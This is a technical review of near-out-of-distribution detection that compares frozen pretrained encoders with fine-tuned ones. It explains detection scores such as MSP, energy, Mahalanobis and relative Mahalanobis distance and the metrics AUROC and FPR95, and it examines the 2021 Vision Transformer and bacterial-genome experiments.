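# Near-Out-of-Distribution Detection: Frozen Features Compared with Fine-Tuned Models

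## What near-OOD detection is and how features are used for it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning system's training data. A classifier that has learned ten kinds of object will give one of its ten labels to any picture, sometimes with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. An OOD detector runs alongside such a classifier, computes a number called an anomaly score for each input, and compares it with a threshold. Inputs below the threshold go to the classifier as usual, and inputs above it go to a person or a safer fallback.

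In-distribution (ID) data are the data the detector should accept. Far-OOD inputs clearly differ from ID data. Near-OOD inputs come from classes outside the training set but resemble the training classes in meaning and style, and they are usually much harder to detect.

Most current detectors work on features, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from its input, rather than on raw pixels or words. The network has often already been trained on a far larger dataset. It is an open question whether it needs further training on the ID data for near-OOD detection to work well. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reported large gains from such training. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reports strong detection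 from newer networks without further training or class labels. The answer matters in practice because further training needs labelled examples and leaves an organisation with a separate copy of the model to maintain for every task. The two findings do not obviously contradict each other, and working out whether they do requires careful definitions.

### Detection and accuracy under shift

In the literature, "OOD performance" can mean either accuracy on shifted data or success at OOD detection. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) uses it for accuracy, the share of pictures a classifier labels correctly when the pictures change but the classes do not. Across ten such datasets, fine-tuning the whole network gave higher average accuracy on familiar data than training only a final layer (85% versus 83%), but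 lower accuracy on shifted data (59% versus 66%). These results are not evidence that frozen features are better for OOD detection, because every picture in the tests has a correct label, whereas OOD detection requires the system to decline to label pictures that have none.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors, distinguishes semantic shift (a new class) from covariate shift (a known class that looks different). A blurry dog is still a dog, so a good classifier should label it and a good detector should accept it as in-distribution (ID). Current detectors are poor at this. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and re-collected pictures of known classes to the ID side of their ImageNet test, most methods lost more than ten percentage points on near-OOD inputs. Some of their apparent ability to detect new classes is evidently sensitivity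 to unfamiliar style.

### How near is near?

The standard example uses three datasets of small colour images. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, including trees, fish, flowers and household devices. CIFAR-10 has ten, including cat, frog and automobile. SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, SVHN is far-OOD and CIFAR-10 is near-OOD. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no classes, but they contain similar kinds of animals and vehicles, and both come from the same larger collection, so image style does little to distinguish them. Fort and colleagues report that the best methods before their work scored close to 99% against SVHN and around 85% against CIFAR-10, on a scale where 50% is chance.

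Beyond this example, there is little agreement on what counts as near. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), calls a dataset near if it has only semantic shift, and far if it also has an obvious change of style. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) measures how far apart the class names are in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a tree of concepts. *FlowCon* (2024) treats CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 as a mixture of near and far.

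Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, tried to put a number on it. They trained three classifiers on the ID classes, showed them OOD pictures, and took the logarithm of the average probability that each ID class received. Values nearer zero mean more confusion and so a nearer pair. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, CIFAR-100 came out between −4.80 and −3.53. With the roles swapped, the range was −7.74 to −4.94, which straddles the dividing line of −6.5 that they had chosen by hand, and they labelled the pair "near & far". Part of that difference is an artefact of counting classes. A classifier with no idea at all would give each of ten classes a log probability of about −2.3, and each of a hundred classes about −4.6. (CIFAR-10 against SVHN, at −7.25 to −6.27, straddles the line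 as well, though they discuss it as far-OOD.)

For ImageNet, a photograph collection that usually has a thousand classes, Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them rather than by meaning. This puts two deliberately hard collections, SSB-hard and NINCO, in the near group. The procedure is sensible, but it guarantees that near-OOD is harder for ImageNet. Where they grouped datasets by meaning, the near group can be easier. On CIFAR-100, their simplest detector scored 80.27% on the near group and 77.76% on the far one.

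Known and unknown classes can be even closer than those in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes an "adjacent" case in which both are facial expressions, possibly on the same face. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) built several benchmarks from the same two image collections by varying the rule for which classes count as ID. They found that a detector's measured performance depended on the rule. A result on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 therefore may not hold for near-OOD detection in general.

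### Encoders, frozen features and fine-tuning

A neural classifier has two parts. The encoder, or backbone, turns an input $x$ into a feature vector $z = \phi(x)$, typically several hundred to a few thousand numbers. The head, usually a single linear layer, turns $z$ into one number per class. These numbers are the logits, written $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for $K$ classes.

Pretraining is the first, large-scale round of training, done without the ID task in mind. It may use labels, as when a network learns to classify images from ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of the usual ImageNet. It may also be self-supervised, meaning that the training signal comes from the data themselves. For example, a language model learns to predict hidden words, or an image model learns to produce similar features for two crops of the same photograph.

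One can use a pretrained encoder with a set of ID examples in three ways. The first is to leave its weights unchanged and read off the feature vectors, which are called frozen features. The second is to train a linear classifier with labels on top of the frozen features, which is called a linear probe. The third is full fine-tuning, which continues training all the weights of the encoder and head together. In the notation of Kumar and colleagues, the prediction is $v^\top g_B(x)$, where $B$ is the encoder's weights and $v$ is the head's. A linear probe changes only $v$, while fine-tuning starts from the pretrained $B$ and changes both.

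Detectors differ in whether the encoder was changed and whether class labels were used, though discussions of frozen and fine-tuned detectors often treat these as a single choice. For instance, *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) ran detectors on frozen encoders but used labels to compute the score. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) trained networks from scratch on the labelled ID data. The grid below sorts the main kinds of detector, and the next part explains their scores.

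| | Without class labels | With class labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoder left as pretrained** | Distance to a single Gaussian, as in Barkley and colleagues; distance to nearest neighbours | Distance to class means, as in Ren and colleagues; linear probe with a score computed from its logits |
| **Encoder trained on ID data** | Self-supervised training on ID images, then a density estimate, as in Keshtmand and colleagues | Full fine-tuning, as in Fort and colleagues; training from scratch, as in Liu and colleagues |

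The terms "frozen" and "pre-trained" can be misleading. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) describes a detector built on a "frozen" network, but that network is a classifier already trained on the ID classes, so it belongs in the bottom right cell. So does the "pre-trained" network of Liu and colleagues, which had learned from CIFAR-10's labels. In both cases, the term means only that nobody changed the weights while building the detector.

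Labels can be used both to train the encoder and to compute the score. Keshtmand and colleagues varied both. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a self-supervised encoder scored 57.6% with a label-free density estimate and 78.4% with a distance to class means. An encoder trained on the labels scored 88.3% and 87.5% with the same two methods. Using class means helped when the encoder had learned without labels, but not when it had been trained on them. The two scoring methods differ in more than their use of labels, but those other differences are unlikely to explain a gap of about twenty points on identical features.

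### The basic scores

The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, and the score is the largest of them:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) suggests that an input is OOD. Computing MSP requires a classification head trained on labeled data. Ren and colleagues therefore could not compute it for the encoders they had not fine-tuned, although a linear probe would have provided the head.

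The energy score of Liu and colleagues uses the same logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a constant called the temperature, and a high energy suggests an OOD input. With $T = 1$, the logarithm of MSP equals $E(x)$ plus the largest logit, so MSP does not depend on the overall level of the logits. For example, with three classes, logits of (14, 4, 4) and (10, 0, 0) give the same softmax probabilities, about 0.9999 for the leading class, but energies of roughly −14 and −10. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a CIFAR-10 picture and an SVHN digit have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Like MSP, energy requires a head and therefore labels.

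Distance-based scores do without the head. The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance (MD) summarises each ID class by its mean feature vector and measures how far a new input lies from the nearest mean. With $N_c$ training examples in class $c$ and $N$ in all,

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

$$\mathrm{MD}(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

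The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much the features vary within classes, and its inverse gives less weight to deviations in directions where they vary more. A deviation of 2 adds 4 to the squared distance in a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 in a direction with a standard deviation of 4. The score works with any encoder, frozen or not, but it needs labels to compute the class means.

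Without labels one can still fit a single Gaussian, the familiar bell curve in many dimensions, to all the ID features at once. This is the label-free MD of Barkley and colleagues:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i, \qquad \Sigma_{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top + \lambda I, \qquad S(x) = (z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma_{g}^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

The small term $\lambda I$ keeps the matrix invertible. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) subtracts a single-Gaussian distance like this one from the class-conditional distance. Because a single Gaussian ignores class structure, it can rank an ID input as more anomalous than an OOD input. Suppose there is one feature and two equally large classes, centred at −3 and +3, each with variance 1. The overall mean is then 0 and the overall variance is 10. An OOD input at 0, in the empty space between the classes, has a class-conditional MD of 9, while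 an ID input at the centre of its class has an MD of 0. The single Gaussian, ignoring $\lambda$, instead scores the OOD input 0 and the ID input 0.9. Real features have many more directions in which an OOD input can differ, so the error may be less severe, but the formula does not rule it out.

The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score avoids this particular failure and needs no labels either. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes it, the score is the distance from an input's feature vector to its $k$-th closest neighbour:

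$$d_k(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest feature vector among the ID training examples. In the two-class example, the input at 0 has few close neighbours and so gets a high score. The price is that the system must store the ID feature vectors and search them for every new input, and someone must choose $k$. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a stored bank of training features is open to privacy attacks.

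The same benchmark shows how much the choice of score matters. With the same images and the same CIFAR-100-trained networks, all of one design, the near-OOD results were 80.91% for the energy score, 80.27% for MSP and 58.69% for class-conditional MD. On CIFAR-10 the results ranged more narrowly, from 84.20% for MD to 90.64% for kNN, and Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best in every case.

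### AUROC and FPR95

The detection percentages given so far are AUROC values, or areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ID input, so random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

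AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but a working system needs one. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

A detector can do well on AUROC and badly on FPR95. Suppose it scores 100 ID inputs and 100 OOD inputs. Of the ID inputs, 94 score below 2 and the other six, perhaps odd photographs of familiar things, score between 8 and 9. Of the OOD inputs, 50 score between 4 and 5 and 50 score above 10. The 50 high-scoring OOD inputs score higher than all 100 ID inputs, and the other 50 score higher than 94 of them. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 5,000 + 4,700 = 9,700 of the 10,000 pairs, an AUROC of 97%. But to accept 95 ID inputs, the threshold has to rise above 8, and every OOD input between 4 and 5 is then accepted too,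 so the FPR95 is 50%.

If just one of the six awkward ID inputs had scored below 2, a threshold of 2 would have accepted 95 ID inputs, and the FPR95 would have been zero. The AUROC would have risen by only half a percentage point, to 97.5%. FPR95 is closer to what an operator cares about, but it can depend on a handful of examples.

Published results show the same divergence. *RankOOD* (2025) lists MSP on CIFAR-10's near-OOD group with an AUROC of 88.03% and an FPR95 of 48.17%. The two metrics can also rank detectors in opposite orders. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, Liu and colleagues found that MSP did slightly better than energy on AUROC (91.89% vs. 90.96%) but clearly worse on FPR95 (48.49% vs. 35.59%).

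Papers also disagree over which class is "positive". Liu and colleagues count ID inputs as positive, as in the definition above. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The choice doesn't affect the AUROC, but in the worked example, switching from the first convention to the second lowers the FPR95 from 50% to 6% for the same scores.

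### What a fair test requires

Comparing frozen features with fine-tuned models requires testing the same pretrained encoder before and after fine-tuning, on the same ID and OOD images with the same resizing. Barkley and colleagues instead compare recent frozen encoders with the older fine-tuned models from Fort and colleagues' 2021 results, so the architecture, pretraining data, use of labels and score also differ. If a newer frozen model matches an older fine-tuned one, that is useful to anyone who wants to avoid fine-tuning, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning the newer model would have done better still.

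A fair comparison must also use the same detection score for the frozen and fine-tuned models. Scores can differ by twenty points on a single network, so a study that applied MD to the frozen encoder and MSP to the fine-tuned one could reach almost any conclusion. Even a shared score can suit one model better than the other, so it is better to run several on both. Comparing a label-free detector on frozen features with a fully fine-tuned classifier changes both the use of labels and the encoder itself. A linear probe is the natural intermediate case because it uses the labels but leaves the encoder unchanged.

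Finally, researchers should not use OOD data to choose which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to report. Ren and colleagues trained a network from scratch to classify bacterial DNA sequences. After 50,000 training steps, the AUROC of class-conditional MD on unfamiliar sequences was 66.19%. After 500,000 steps it had fallen to 53.10%, barely above chance, although accuracy on the known classes had risen from 82.20% to 85.71%. Choosing between these checkpoints by OOD results would give a reported AUROC about 13 points higher than choosing by ID accuracy, which is all a researcher can measure before any OOD inputs appear.

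Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier work for tuning detectors on the same OOD data used in the final test. They instead use a separate validation set whose classes do not overlap with the test classes. For CIFAR, though, the validation images come from Tiny ImageNet, as does one of the near-OOD test sets, so tuning still draws on some advance knowledge of what the outliers will look like. Picking checkpoints this way can improve results only for the fine-tuned models in a comparison, because a frozen encoder has no ID training run to stop early. However, frozen detectors also have settings to choose. Barkley and colleagues chose the noise level for one of their two detectors by its results on SVHN against CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and kept it fixed for every other test.

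## The 2021 Vision Transformer experiments that favoured fine-tuning

The claim that fine-tuning improves near-OOD detection comes largely from a 2021 paper by Fort and colleagues. Its main result is an increase in AUROC from about 85% to about 96% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. The increase came from Vision Transformers (ViTs), networks that cut an image into patches and use attention to pass information between them.

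### Setup and main result

Fort and colleagues took public ViT checkpoints pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned all their weights to classify either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They used ViT-B_16, a plain transformer, and R50+ViT-B_16, which puts a ResNet-50 (an older kind of image network built from convolutions) in front of the transformer. They reported that fine-tuning gave better features without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering the training images.

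They then took each image's features from the layer just before the logits and scored the test images by class-conditional MD. They also computed MSP from the same networks. They used no OOD images in training. The MD method uses the ID labels twice, first to fine-tune the encoder and then to compute the class means.

| Fine-tuned model | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, MD | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, MSP | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, MD |
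|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M R50x1 | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% | 95.52% |
| BiT-M R101x3 | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% | 94.55% |
| MLP-Mixer-B_16 | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% | 97.85% |
| ViT-B_16 | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% | 98.42% |
| R50+ViT-B_16 | 91.71% | 96.23% | 92.08% | 98.52% |

The previous best result came from OpenHybrid. *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes this system, which trains an encoder, a classifier and a density estimator together. The density estimator is a normalising flow, a network that computes how probable a feature vector is. Fort and colleagues plot OpenHybrid at 85.6% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and at 95.1% with the datasets swapped. The better ViT scored more than ten points higher in the first direction and about three and a half points higher in the second, where there was less room to improve.

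Despite an AUROC of 96.23%, the FPR95 was 18.73% with OOD inputs counted as positive. A detector set to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 images would therefore also wrongly flag nearly one in five CIFAR-100 images. With MSP, the FPR95 was 37.73%.

For comparison, Fort and colleagues tried the task themselves and estimated human performance at 96% AUROC. They built a simple interface that displayed twenty images at a time, drawn from both datasets, and asked the user to click on those belonging to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Three sessions in April 2021 covered 3,780 images and gave a weighted average of 95.90%. (A click is a yes-or-no answer, so this is just the average of two rates, the share of CIFAR-10 images clicked and the share of CIFAR-100 images left alone.)

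The person's score is not directly comparable with the ViT's 96.23%, because the person had to remember only ten classes, while the ViT had to detect images from outside the hundred CIFAR-100 classes. The same ViT design scored 98.52% when the known classes were the ten CIFAR-10 classes, as they were for the person. Fort and colleagues point out that this version of the task is easier for humans, and they do not claim that 96% is the best a person could do.

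Some of the remaining errors arguably come from wrong labels and overlapping classes in the benchmark. The two CIFAR-10 images that the fine-tuned ViT scored as most similar to CIFAR-100 were a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer. Fox and kangaroo are both CIFAR-100 classes, so the detector was right to accept these images, and no detector could get a perfect score without reproducing the labelling mistakes. The next images were automobiles and trucks that resembled CIFAR-100's buses and streetcars. CIFAR-10's "truck" and CIFAR-100's "pickup truck" also cover similar vehicles.

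### Architecture, pretraining labels and accuracy

OpenHybrid and the fine-tuned ViTs differ in architecture, pretraining and detection score, so the ten-point gain can't be credited to fine-tuning alone. The choice of score explains only part of the gain, since ViT-B_16 reached 91.89% even with MSP, the simplest baseline, and MD added less than four points.

The Big Transfer (BiT) models, a family of large ResNets, were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fully fine-tuned, as the ViTs were. The smaller BiT model scored 81.71%, below OpenHybrid, so large-scale pretraining followed by fine-tuning is evidently not enough to produce a good near-OOD detector. The larger BiT model scored 90.10%, still more than five points below ViT-B_16, although it classified CIFAR-100 slightly more accurately.

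Fort and colleagues suggest that the transformer architecture may explain the difference. If so, attention is probably not the crucial ingredient, because MLP-Mixer, which uses fully connected layers instead to pass information between patches, scored 95.31%, almost the same as ViT-B_16. Fort and colleagues take this as further evidence that pretraining helps ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the data, because every model in the comparison was both pretrained and fine-tuned, and the scores don't show how much each step contributed.

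Fort and colleagues did test one aspect of pretraining, its use of labels. They fine-tuned a DINO version of ViT-B_16 on CIFAR-100 in the usual way. DINO is a self-supervised method, so it trains the image encoder without labels, and they describe this model as pretrained on ImageNet-21k. It reached an accuracy of 88.95% and an MD AUROC of 88.78%. The ordinary ViT-B_16 was more accurate, at 90.95%, so they also fine-tuned it for fewer steps to allow a closer comparison. This early-stopped version had an accuracy of 88.71% and an MD AUROC of 93.05%.

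Fort and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of about four points to the labels used in pretraining. This is plausible, but DINO also differs in its training procedure. The comparison with OpenHybrid also depends on the detection score, since the fine-tuned DINO model beat it with MD but not with MSP, which gave 81.25%.

DINO was pretrained without labels, but it was then fine-tuned with all the CIFAR-100 labels, and MD used them again, so the result does not show how well label-free detection works. The experiment also did not test DINO with its weights frozen. Barkley and colleagues later studied the frozen case with DINOv3, a much newer encoder from the same family.

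In their supplement, Fort and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC at successive checkpoints as ViT-B_16 was fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The two rose together roughly linearly. Training with augmentation was slower but followed the same relationship. A line fitted only to the ViT-B_16 checkpoints also passed close to the results for larger ViTs, including ViT-L_16, which had 94.73% accuracy and 97.98% AUROC. An ensemble of ViTs reached 98.11% AUROC, the highest they report without known outliers.

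The relationship does not hold for every kind of model. The larger BiT and the DINO model both detected outliers noticeably worse than a supervised ViT of similar accuracy. More importantly for the question of fine-tuning, Fort and colleagues did not fit a linear probe to the untuned ViT, so the checkpoint series contains only models whose encoders had already changed.

Accuracy and detection are also strongly linked without fine-tuning. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) examined CLIP encoders, which learn from images paired with captions, and left their weights unchanged. It measured accuracy by classifying each image from its 20 nearest neighbours, and detected outliers by their similarity to the single nearest neighbour. A straight line relating the CLIP models' accuracy to their AUROC had an R² above 0.92 (1 would be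 a perfect fit) on all four benchmarks, including both CIFAR directions. It seems that encoders which separate the known classes well also tend to reveal unknown ones. Fine-tuning is one way to get such an encoder, and using a better pretrained model may be another.

### The untuned encoder

For detection without known outliers, Fort and colleagues give no AUROC for the ViT before fine-tuning. Their evidence against that model is mainly a plot of feature vectors from three networks: a small ResNet trained only on CIFAR-100, the pretrained ViT, and the same kind of ViT after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. They projected the vectors onto two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Each panel shows images from two known classes, sunflowers and turtles, and one unknown class, automobiles, with colour indicating the Mahalanobis distance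 (MD).

In the ResNet panel, the classes overlap and the automobiles get low distances. The pretrained ViT separates the classes well, but its outlier scores do not separate the automobiles from those classes. After fine-tuning, the classes form tight clusters and the automobiles get high distances.

The PCA plot helps illustrate what fine-tuning might do, but it is weak evidence because it covers only three of 110 classes and two of several hundred dimensions. PCA also keeps the directions with the most variation, whereas MD gives extra weight to directions in which the features vary little within a class, so the plot can leave out much of what determines the score. Ren and colleagues soon found that fine-tuning did help, as the plot suggested, raising MD's result on ViT-B_16 from 67.19% to 94.42%.

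The 2021 paper contains one direct numerical comparison of tuned and untuned encoders, in an experiment that Fort and colleagues call few-shot outlier exposure. They give the detector a handful of labelled outliers in advance, and argue that this is realistic for safety-critical systems, whose operators might be willing to collect some examples or might add each outlier to the training data once they find it.

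The procedure starts with feature vectors from R50+ViT-B_16, either as pretrained or after fine-tuning on the ID data. On top of these features they trained a new linear classifier whose classes were the $K$ known classes plus the $O$ outlier classes. The confidence score is the total probability that the classifier gives to the known classes:

$$s(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} p(y=c \mid x)$$

A low value suggests an outlier. Because there are far more ID images than outliers, they repeated each outlier during training by a factor of

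$$\frac{|D_{\text{in}}|}{|D_{\text{out}}|}\cdot\frac{O}{K}$$

where $|D_{\text{in}}|$ and $|D_{\text{out}}|$ are the numbers of ID and outlier training images. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. With one image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the factor is (50,000 / 10) × (10 / 100) = 500. Each outlier then appears 500 times, which matches the 500 images in each CIFAR-100 class.

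This is a paired comparison, in which only the fine-tuning differs.

| Outlier images per class | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, untuned | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, tuned | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, untuned | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.73% | 98.70% | 94.35% | 98.96% |
| 2 | 92.94% | 99.02% | 95.10% | 99.11% |
| 3 | 93.25% | 99.16% | 95.60% | 99.17% |
| 10 | 95.73% | 99.46% | 96.42% | 99.29% |
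| 100 | 97.70% | 99.67% | 97.38% | 99.50% |

Fine-tuning helped in every row. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, its advantage was ten points with one outlier image per class, but only two with 100. This narrowing suggests that the pretrained features already contained most of the information needed to tell the two datasets apart. With 1,000 outlier images in total, a linear classifier on untuned features scored 97.70%, higher than the 96.23% that the fine-tuned encoder achieved with MD and no outliers. The untuned encoder lacked a way to find the useful directions among its features without outlier examples. A different detection score might have found some of them.

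The gap between the two encoders narrowed less in relative terms. AUROC can't exceed 100%, so two good detectors will always score within a few points of each other. The share of ID–OOD pairs ranked in the wrong order shows the relative difference more clearly. With one outlier per class, the untuned encoder misranked 11.27% of pairs and the tuned one 1.30%, a ratio of nearly nine. With 100 per class, the shares were 2.30% and 0.33%, a ratio of seven, so the tuned encoder kept most of its proportional lead even though both improved a great deal. In the opposite direction, the ratio hardly changed, from 5.4 to 5.2.

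The experiment also provides limited evidence about detecting classes that nobody anticipated, because the outliers used for training came from the same ten classes as the outliers in the test. The classifier was partly learning to recognise those classes, such as automobiles and frogs.

Fort and colleagues then replaced outlier images with outlier names. They used a frozen CLIP model with no training on either CIFAR dataset. CLIP can measure how well an image matches a piece of text, so they compared each image with the names of the CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 classes. They converted the similarities to probabilities with a softmax and added up the probabilities of the CIFAR-100 names. The AUROC was 94.68%, within two points of the fine-tuned ViT, but this result depended mostly on knowing the names of the outliers. With only the CIFAR-100 names, the AUROC was 69.49%. Adding made-up outlier names,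 formed by putting "the opposite of" before each CIFAR-100 name, lowered it to 61.37%.

### Bacterial genomes

Fort and colleagues made the same argument using DNA sequences. The benchmark comes from *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) and addresses a problem in identifying bacteria. Roughly 60–80% of the sequences in a real sample can come from classes that nobody has studied before, and a classifier will assign all of them to classes it knows. The ID data are sequences from ten classes discovered before 2011. The validation OOD data come from sixty classes discovered between 2011 and 2016, and the test OOD data from another sixty discovered after 2016. Each sequence is 250 letters long and uses only A, C, G and T.

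The encoder was a small transformer trained like BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words. Fort and colleagues masked 15% of the letters in DNA sequences and trained the network for 300,000 steps to predict them. It predicted 48.35% of the masked letters correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four letters. They then averaged the features over each sequence, added a linear head for the ten known classes, and fine-tuned all the weights with labels for another 100,000 steps.

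| Model | Accuracy | MD AUROC | MSP AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network from earlier work | 85.93% | 64.75% | 65.84% |
| BERT-style transformer, pretrained and fine-tuned | 89.84% | 77.49% | 73.53% |

The rise of almost 13 points with MD is large, but the detector was still far from usable. To catch 95% of the unknown bacteria, it would also have flagged 68.22% of the known ones. However, the transformer's MD results for the sixty test classes were weakly related to each class's genetic distance from the known bacteria (r² = 0.127), with more distant classes easier to detect, while the convolutional network's results showed no such relation (r² = 0.000).

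Fort and colleagues give about 66% as the previous state of the art, which is the best result for MSP on the convolutional network. However, *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* presents its own method as the best on the benchmark. That method compares the probability of a sequence under two generative models, one of which captures only background statistics such as the general mix of letters. The 13-point gain is therefore over earlier classifiers that used the same score, and not necessarily over the best detector available.

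The transformer also benefited from the validation data. Fort and colleagues added the unlabelled validation sequences, which include both known and unknown bacteria, to the pretraining set. They then used validation OOD data to select the best checkpoint separately for MD and MSP. The test classes were different, but the selection still appears to have mattered a good deal for MD. Ren and colleagues report the same 77.49% as a peak early in fine-tuning, when test accuracy was 83.97%, not the 89.84% listed beside it in the table above.

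As with the images, there is no score for the pretrained encoder without fine-tuning or known outliers. The closest comparison is again the few-shot experiment, which here used a small nonlinear classifier instead of a linear one. With one labelled example from each unknown class, the AUROC was 74.95% on the untuned features and 82.21% on the tuned ones. With 100 examples per class, it was 82.17% and 88.49%. The extra outliers did little to make up for the missing fine-tuning, narrowing the gap only from 7.3 to 6.3 points. For the ViT on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the same increase in examples had narrowed it from ten points to two.

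## The same models before and after fine-tuning

Fort and colleagues reported how well fine-tuned Vision Transformers detect near-OOD images, but gave no matching figure for the same networks before fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues, a group that included all three members of the earlier team, supplied such figures in the same year. They computed class-conditional MD on frozen features from pretrained encoders for images, text and DNA, then fine-tuned most of the encoders on labelled ID data and computed MD again. They also proposed a second score, relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD). The apparent benefit of fine-tuning depends heavily on which of the two scores one uses.

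### RMD as a likelihood ratio

RMD compares how well an input fits its nearest ID class with how well it fits the ID data as a whole. The class means $\mu_k$ and shared covariance $\Sigma$ from MD define a Gaussian $p_k$ for each class. The single Gaussian for all the ID features, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, serves as the background $p_0$. For a feature vector $z$ with $D$ dimensions, the log density under class $k$ is

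$$\log p_k(z) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{MD}_k(z) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| - \tfrac{D}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The background density has the same form, with $\mathrm{MD}_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ in place of $\mathrm{MD}_k$ and $\Sigma$. Subtracting one from the other removes the last term:

$$\log \frac{p_k(z)}{p_0(z)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{MD}_k(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_0|}{|\Sigma|}$$

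The term with the determinants is the same for every input and every class, so it cannot change how a detector ranks inputs. Dropping it and multiplying by −2 leaves the score:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(x) = \min_k \big[\mathrm{MD}_k(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)\big]$$

A high RMD means that even the closest class fits the input poorly compared with the background. The idea comes from the earlier likelihood-ratio method for bacterial DNA.

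To see what the subtraction does, suppose there are two features and two equally large ID classes with means (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and each feature has variance 1 within each class. The overall mean is (0, 0). The overall variance is 5 for the first feature (1 within each class plus 4 from the spread of the class means) and 1 for the second, so $\Sigma_0$ is diag(5, 1).

| Input | MD | Distance to single Gaussian | RMD |
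|---|---|---|---|
| OOD input at (0, 0), between the classes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| ID input at (2, 2), an unusual member of the second class | 4 | 4.8 | −0.8 |
| Input at (2, 6) | 36 | 36.8 | −0.8 |

MD gives the first two inputs the same score, since each lies two standard deviations from the nearest class mean. The single label-free Gaussian ranks them in the wrong order, giving the OOD input the lowest possible distance. RMD ranks them correctly. The ID input is unusual only along the second axis, where the classes do not differ, so that deviation adds 4 to both distances and cancels when RMD subtracts one from the other.

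The third input shows the drawback of this cancellation. It lies six standard deviations from its class mean, so MD would flag it. But its deviation is also along the second axis, so its RMD is the same as that of an input at the class mean. RMD therefore works well only if OOD inputs differ from ID inputs in the directions that separate the ID classes.

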